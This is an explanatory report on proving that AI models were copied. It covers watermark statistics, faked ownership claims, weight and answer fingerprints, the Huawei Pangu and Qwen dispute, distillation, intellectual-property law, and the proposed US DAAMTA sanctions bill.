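P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k pictures out of 20. For k = 18 it is 190, so the chance of exactly 18 matches is 190 × 0.1¹⁸ × 0.9², or about 1.54 in 10¹⁶. Adding the much smaller chances of 19 and 20 matches brings the total to about 1.56 in 10¹⁶. If the owner tested a million unrelated models this way, the chance that any of them would match on 18 or more pictures would be less than 1 in 6 billion.

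The calculation rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show who copied the model. The seller of the suspect model may have bought it in good faith from someone else, or have a licence that the owner has forgotten.

### How to fake a claim of ownership

An impostor can get a perfect score on a model they had nothing to do with by sending it 20 abstract pictures, recording its answers, and claiming that these were secret labels they had chosen beforehand. They could also prepare 200 pictures with random labels, find the 20 or so whose labels match the model's answers by chance, and show only those.

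The published commitment prevents the first trick if it is dated before the impostor could first query the model. Preventing the second trick requires someone other than the claimant to choose which of the committed pictures count.

An impostor who has stolen the weights can also add their own watermark, so that the model recognises both sets of secret pictures. Adi and colleagues tried this by planting 100 new pictures in a marked model and then training it further. The model still recognised the original pictures, but its score on the new ones fell sharply. The owner can also produce an older copy of the model that doesn't contain the impostor's mark. An owner who never added a watermark is in a weaker position, because the stolen copy may contain only the impostor's.

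Each test can reveal some of the secret pictures, and a pirate who knows them can train the model to label them differently, so that they no longer serve as evidence. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several sets and revealing one at a time, or using a cryptographic protocol that proves the match without revealing the pictures.

### What a watermark survives

Adi and colleagues assumed that a pirate would try to remove the watermark by training the model further, with as much data as the owner had. They tested four versions of this attack, from adjusting only the last layer to replacing it and retraining the whole network. A watermark that had been in the model from the start of training survived all four almost intact. One added to a finished model was much weaker, and retraining the whole network removed a large part of it.

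The researchers also retrained marked models on a different set of photographs. The model that began with ten categories still matched 72 of the 100 secret pictures, and the one that began with 100 categories matched 62, both far above chance. But the new task had different categories, so the researchers had to put the original last layer back before running the test. An owner would need access to the pirate's weights to do the same.

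A pirate who runs the model as a service could also evade the test by recognising its inputs. Customers rarely send abstract swirls to a model that sorts photographs, so the pirate could give such pictures random labels. Secret inputs that look ordinary would be harder to filter out.

### Fingerprints in the weights

A fingerprint needs no preparation, so it can help an owner who never added a watermark. Models trained separately start from different random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) uses this fact to test statistically for copying. The test calculates how unlikely the similarity between two models' finished weights would be if they had started from separate random weights.

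A pirate can disguise a model's weights without changing what the model does. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the file but leaves every answer the same. The fingerprinting method *AWM* therefore finds the best match between the parts of the two models before comparing them with a measure designed to cancel out such changes.

Its developers tested it on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs of language models. The related pairs covered six kinds of change, including fine-tuning, long further pretraining, the removal of some weights, and conversion to a different design. They report strong results on all six and almost no false matches. With only 90 unrelated pairs, though, even zero false matches would be consistent with a true false-match rate of about 3%, which is high for evidence in a lawsuit.

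*Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared four methods of fingerprinting a model by its weights, including AWM. On ten pairs in which one model was a further-trained version of the other, every method gave a similarity of at least 0.996 out of 1, and adding noise made almost no difference. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore does little to hide a stolen model from someone who can examine its weights.

Other methods compare the models' internal activity. The tester feeds both models the same texts, records the numbers that one layer in each model produces, and checks whether texts that produce similar numbers in one model also do so in the other. This also works on models of different sizes. Researchers report that it can still identify a model after fine-tuning and merging.

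Merging, which combines the weights of two models, can make direct comparison of the weights harder. The average of two unrelated models with weights of similar size would have a correlation of only about 0.71 with each. But averaging unrelated models usually produces nonsense, so people mostly merge models that share an ancestor. A fingerprint can still identify that ancestor, but it may not show which of its descendants were merged.

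### The accusation against Huawei's Pangu model

On 4 July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller Alibaba model. Pangu Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights and uses only some of them for each token. A developer can make such a model by "upcycling", which means copying parts of an ordinary model into the new design and training the result further.

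The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), used a very simple fingerprint. Each layer of a language model has four tables of weights, called Q, K, V and O, that control how it relates the words of a text to each other. For each type of table, the method calculates one number per layer, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the weights are spread. It then rescales these numbers and measures how closely they rise and fall together across the layers of the two models, with a score of 1 meaning that they do so perfectly.

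| Table of weights | Correlation between Pangu Pro and Qwen-2.5 14B |
|---|---|
| Q | 0.867 |
| K | 0.928 |
| V | 0.939 |
| O | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Most pairs of the 12 models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models whose origins were public. One was a mixture-of-experts model that Alibaba had upcycled from an earlier Qwen model, and its pattern remained close to the original's.

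The group also found similar patterns in the feed-forward layers, another part of the network. *LLM Fingerprint*, an unofficial copy of the group's deleted repository, describes similar patterns in the biases, which are constants added in the Q, K and V calculations. The group considered this especially strong evidence because these biases were a distinctive feature of early Qwen models. TMTPost's *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model* (2025) reports that Huawei's published code also contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

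Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day. It said it had developed the model from scratch on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code and said it had followed the licences and marked the code accordingly. The use of open-source code would explain the copyright notice, which is evidence of shared code but not of shared weights. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

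Developers who discussed the case online objected that standard deviations are too weak a basis for such a claim. An invented example with four layers shows why:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Layer 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Layer 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Layer 4 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Correlation with A | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Model B is a copy of A with every weight doubled, and the method correctly ignores the doubling. Model C is unrelated to A, but its weights also spread out towards the third layer and narrow again, so it scores almost as high. Real models have more layers, but the method still reduces billions of weights to a few dozen numbers per table. Similar designs and training methods could produce similar curves without copying.

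The paper's figures support this objection. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so some models from the same developer came close to Pangu's 0.927. *Who Built This Model?* found that a fingerprint called PDF, which appears to be the method Yoon and colleagues call parameter distribution fingerprinting, partly lost its ability to distinguish models in the same series. Yoon and colleagues also gave no rate of false matches, and 12 models would be too few to estimate one well.

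The evidence justifies suspicion but doesn't prove that Huawei copied the weights. HonestAGI deleted its analysis from GitHub, but the deletion is weak evidence either way. Both companies have published their models, so an independent laboratory could apply a stronger test such as AWM. Huawei could also release intermediate versions from early in training, which would show whether the model began with random weights.

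Alibaba had released Qwen-2.5 14B under a licence that lets others adapt it if they keep the required notices, so the accusation concerned honesty and credit more than lost sales. Huawei still had a lot to lose. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* points out that the company was presenting Pangu as evidence that its chips could compete with the American chips that export controls keep out of China.

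### Fingerprints from a model's answers

An owner who can't see a suspected copy's weights has to compare its answers with the original's. Suppose the owner asks the original model 100 times to name a colour, and it answers "blue" 70 times, "red" 20 times and "green" 10 times. If the suspected copy gives nearly the same split on this and many similar questions, it may be the same model under another name.

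*One Token Is Enough* (2026) tested a fingerprint made from one-word answers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, it wrongly matched 7.3% of different models and missed 7.3% of true matches. An owner who checked 1,000 unrelated models at that threshold would get about 73 false matches, so the method can help an owner choose which models to investigate but can't prove that one was copied.

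The answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were surprisingly close to those of an openly published Qwen model, about as close as two samples from the same model usually are. *One Token Is Enough* makes no claim about intent and allows for innocent explanations. The method failed on a model that Nvidia openly derived from Llama 3.3. That model's answers looked more like Qwen's than like any Llama model's, apparently because heavy further training had overwritten the signs of its origin.

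*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* searches for unusual prompts that make a particular model consistently prefer certain words. It tests these prompts on about 700 variants of five models, made by training the models further or storing their weights less precisely, and reports a high detection rate with almost no false matches. As with watermarks, a pirate who recognises the test prompts can change the answers.

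### Why a distilled copy is hard to prove

Distillation defeats most of these methods. The student starts from its own weights, so *Independence Tests for Language Models* counts student and teacher as independent. A watermark made of secret pictures usually doesn't transfer to the student, because the people training it don't know which pictures to show the teacher. A language model's provider can instead mark the generated text by making the model slightly favour words chosen with a secret key. Yoon and colleagues note that another model can remove this mark by paraphrasing the text.

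*TokenPrint* (2026) looked for traces of the teacher in the student's answers. It used models that DeepSeek had openly made by training Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its own R1. For several of these students, the fingerprint correctly pointed to the model the student had started from or to a close relative. It was much less successful at finding the teacher. The table shows how often each model's most likely first token matched that of DeepSeek-V3, which served as the teacher in this test:

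| Model | Openly distilled from DeepSeek? | Agreement with DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B and 14B | No | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 14B | Yes | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 83% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 69% |

As a group, the distilled models did not differ clearly from other models by Chinese developers. A difference as large as the one measured would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

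The two Llama models are more informative, since the distilled one agreed with DeepSeek ten percentage points more often than the original did. An outsider could compare them only because both are public.

### Why copyright in weights is uncertain

An owner who can prove copying still needs a law that forbids it. American copyright law requires a human author. The program that trains a model is clearly protected because programmers wrote it. The model's weights are harder to classify because a computer calculated these numbers and no person chose them.

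Developers can reply that people made the important decisions when they chose the design, selected the training data and repeatedly adjusted the process, much as a photographer chooses a scene and lets the camera record it. But a photographer can roughly foresee the picture, while nobody can foresee a single weight. Developers could also argue that weights are part of a computer program, since the model can't run without them.

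The uncertainty matters most when someone copies the model file. In distillation the student has different weights, so the teacher's owner would have to claim copyright in the teacher's answers. A machine also wrote those answers, and providers' terms often give customers whatever rights exist in them. American developers who claimed such rights would also draw attention to their own training data. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, notes that who owns the data in AI systems is itself disputed.

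Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, sued the company Yirui over a copied model for a camera effect that turns people into comic-book drawings. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court treated the copying as unfair competition. This approach protects the work and money that went into a model, so the owner doesn't have to show that the weights are a creative work. The case concerned a model's structure and weights, and it is less clear how the same reasoning would apply to a student model that shares neither.

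### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade-secret law is a better fit for weights kept on a guarded server. It protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information doesn't have to be creative. Prosecutors can also use the law against insiders, as they did over the Google documents in the Ding case. A model that a developer ships unencrypted inside a phone app is much harder to call a secret.

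Trade secret law is hard to apply to querying a public service because the provider deliberately sends the answers to its customers. American law also allows people to work out a secret by studying a product they obtained honestly. A company that opened one account in its own name and studied the answers could argue that it did just that. A company that used thousands of accounts under false names would have a weaker argument, since the law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. The provider would still have to identify the secret, which is easier for a hidden chain of thought than for ordinary answers.

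Contracts deal with querying more directly. A provider's terms of service can forbid customers to train other models on the answers, whether or not the answers are secret or protected by copyright. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. If a reseller opens the accounts and sells the answers to a laboratory, the provider's contract is with the reseller, who may have used a false name or live in a country where an American judgment is hard to enforce. The provider would also have to prove the amount of its loss, and it may not know which answers were used to train the student model or how much they helped.

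### The White House memorandum and DAAMTA

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on what it calls adversarial distillation. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum commits the government to share information about distillation campaigns with American developers, help them coordinate, and develop best practices with them. The government will also "explore a range of measures" against foreign companies, but the memorandum imposes none.

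A bill in Congress goes further. Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or DAAMTA, on 15 April. It would give the State Department 180 days to find out which foreign companies extract capabilities from closed American models and who supplies them with fraudulent accounts. The government would then:

- publish a list of the attackers;
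- decide whether to put them on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them;
- be able to freeze their property under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

The last of these is optional. The president "may" freeze the property, which leaves room to offer a company leniency if it stops.

The bill avoids the dispute over what kind of right an owner has. It counts someone as the owner of a model if they are American and hold trade secrets, copyright, patents, contractual rights or any sufficient combination of these.

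The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to 0, according to the bill-tracking site The Lobby (2026). Just Security reported that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The proposal had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it.

In June, GovExec (2026) reported that the president had signed a memorandum ordering the defence secretary and the head of the NSA to work with companies on protecting models from theft and copying. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" when Chinese firms' covert distillation crosses the line into theft of intellectual property, but he did not define that line, as Lyngaas reports. On 22 October, two representatives, one from each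 party, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. The bill would have NIST agree with the industry on a definition of distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

### The case for sanctions

Supporters argue that developers can't stop distillation on their own. A provider can close an account, but the laboratory behind it loses little and opens another. Just Security argues that only the government can make the penalties for distillation outweigh the benefits. Losing access to American chips or payments would hurt a company much more than losing a few thousand accounts.

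FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that distillation partly undoes the export controls on AI chips, because a Chinese company that can copy an American model's abilities needs fewer chips to reach the same level. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* also recommends that the government address this link, which NSTM-4 leaves out. Hansen hopes that slowing Chinese competitors would give American developers more time to make their models safe. The benefit depends on the developers using that time for safety, which the bill doesn't require.

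A government investigation could also produce better evidence. Just Security, which favours sanctions, conceded in the spring that the public record did not show how much any particular laboratory relied on distillation, and that the debate had rested on disclosures by the companies targeted by it. The September advisory did not settle that question. The bill would require the government to send Congress an unclassified report, though sensitive details could go in a secret annex.

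AI companies can also respond by sharing information about distillation, which needs no sanctions and would place little burden on honest users. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share some, but their lawyers worry that cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law. Just Security suggests official guidance, followed by a law that explicitly permits such sharing.

### Objections, and the effect on research and open models

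The main objection is to the bill's definition of an attack. The version introduced in April treats unauthorised extraction as an attack if it involves getting round access controls, using false or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training other models on the answers. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports the criticism that terms of service are private contracts, which differ between companies and can change at any time. A company could therefore widen the reach of a federal sanctions law by changing its terms.

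The definition sets no minimum scale. Suppose a doctoral student in Toronto asks an American chatbot 500 questions and uses the answers to train a small program that detects dangerous medical advice. If the chatbot's terms forbid training any other model, the student meets the third condition. The student would also be an "entity of concern" under the bill's text, which covers any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only those linked to China or Russia. The government would be very unlikely to sanction a student, but a university's lawyers might still advise against the project. The committee amended the bill before approving it and may have changed these provisions.

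The critics propose instead requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. That would still cover the large campaigns alleged in 2026 and would exclude the student. It might miss a laboratory that buys answers from a reseller without opening false accounts itself, but the bill already has a separate category for resellers, so the narrower definition seems to lose little coverage.

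Evidence is a harder problem. The bill lets the government infer a company's purpose from the volume and timing of its requests, their focus on particular skills, and the coordinated use of several accounts. Most of that information comes from the providers, and the *TokenPrint* results show that fingerprints can't yet verify it independently. The critics 何 describes want a public summary of the evidence for every name on the list. This would let a wrongly accused company respond to the evidence, but it would also show real attackers how they were detected.

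Sanctions would affect many people who never distilled anything. Cloud companies would have to check whether customers were connected to a listed laboratory. Many American firms have built products on the same Chinese companies' open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A small firm might have to replace the model at the centre of its product because the developer had distilled Anthropic's models. Just Security warns that freezing a company's property would raise hard questions for these firms, and recommends exemptions and time to adjust.

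Developers of open models would gain little from the bill, which protects only closed models with American owners. It would not cover an American company whose open model someone else relabelled as their own. One report calls for explicit protection of open-source development and safety research, which the April text leaves to the terms set by each model's owner. Abilities that have already spread would also be hard to contain with sanctions. Just Security cites an analysis which found that other Chinese laboratories pick up extracted abilities through published methods and open models, and a list of named companies can't easily cover those laboratories.
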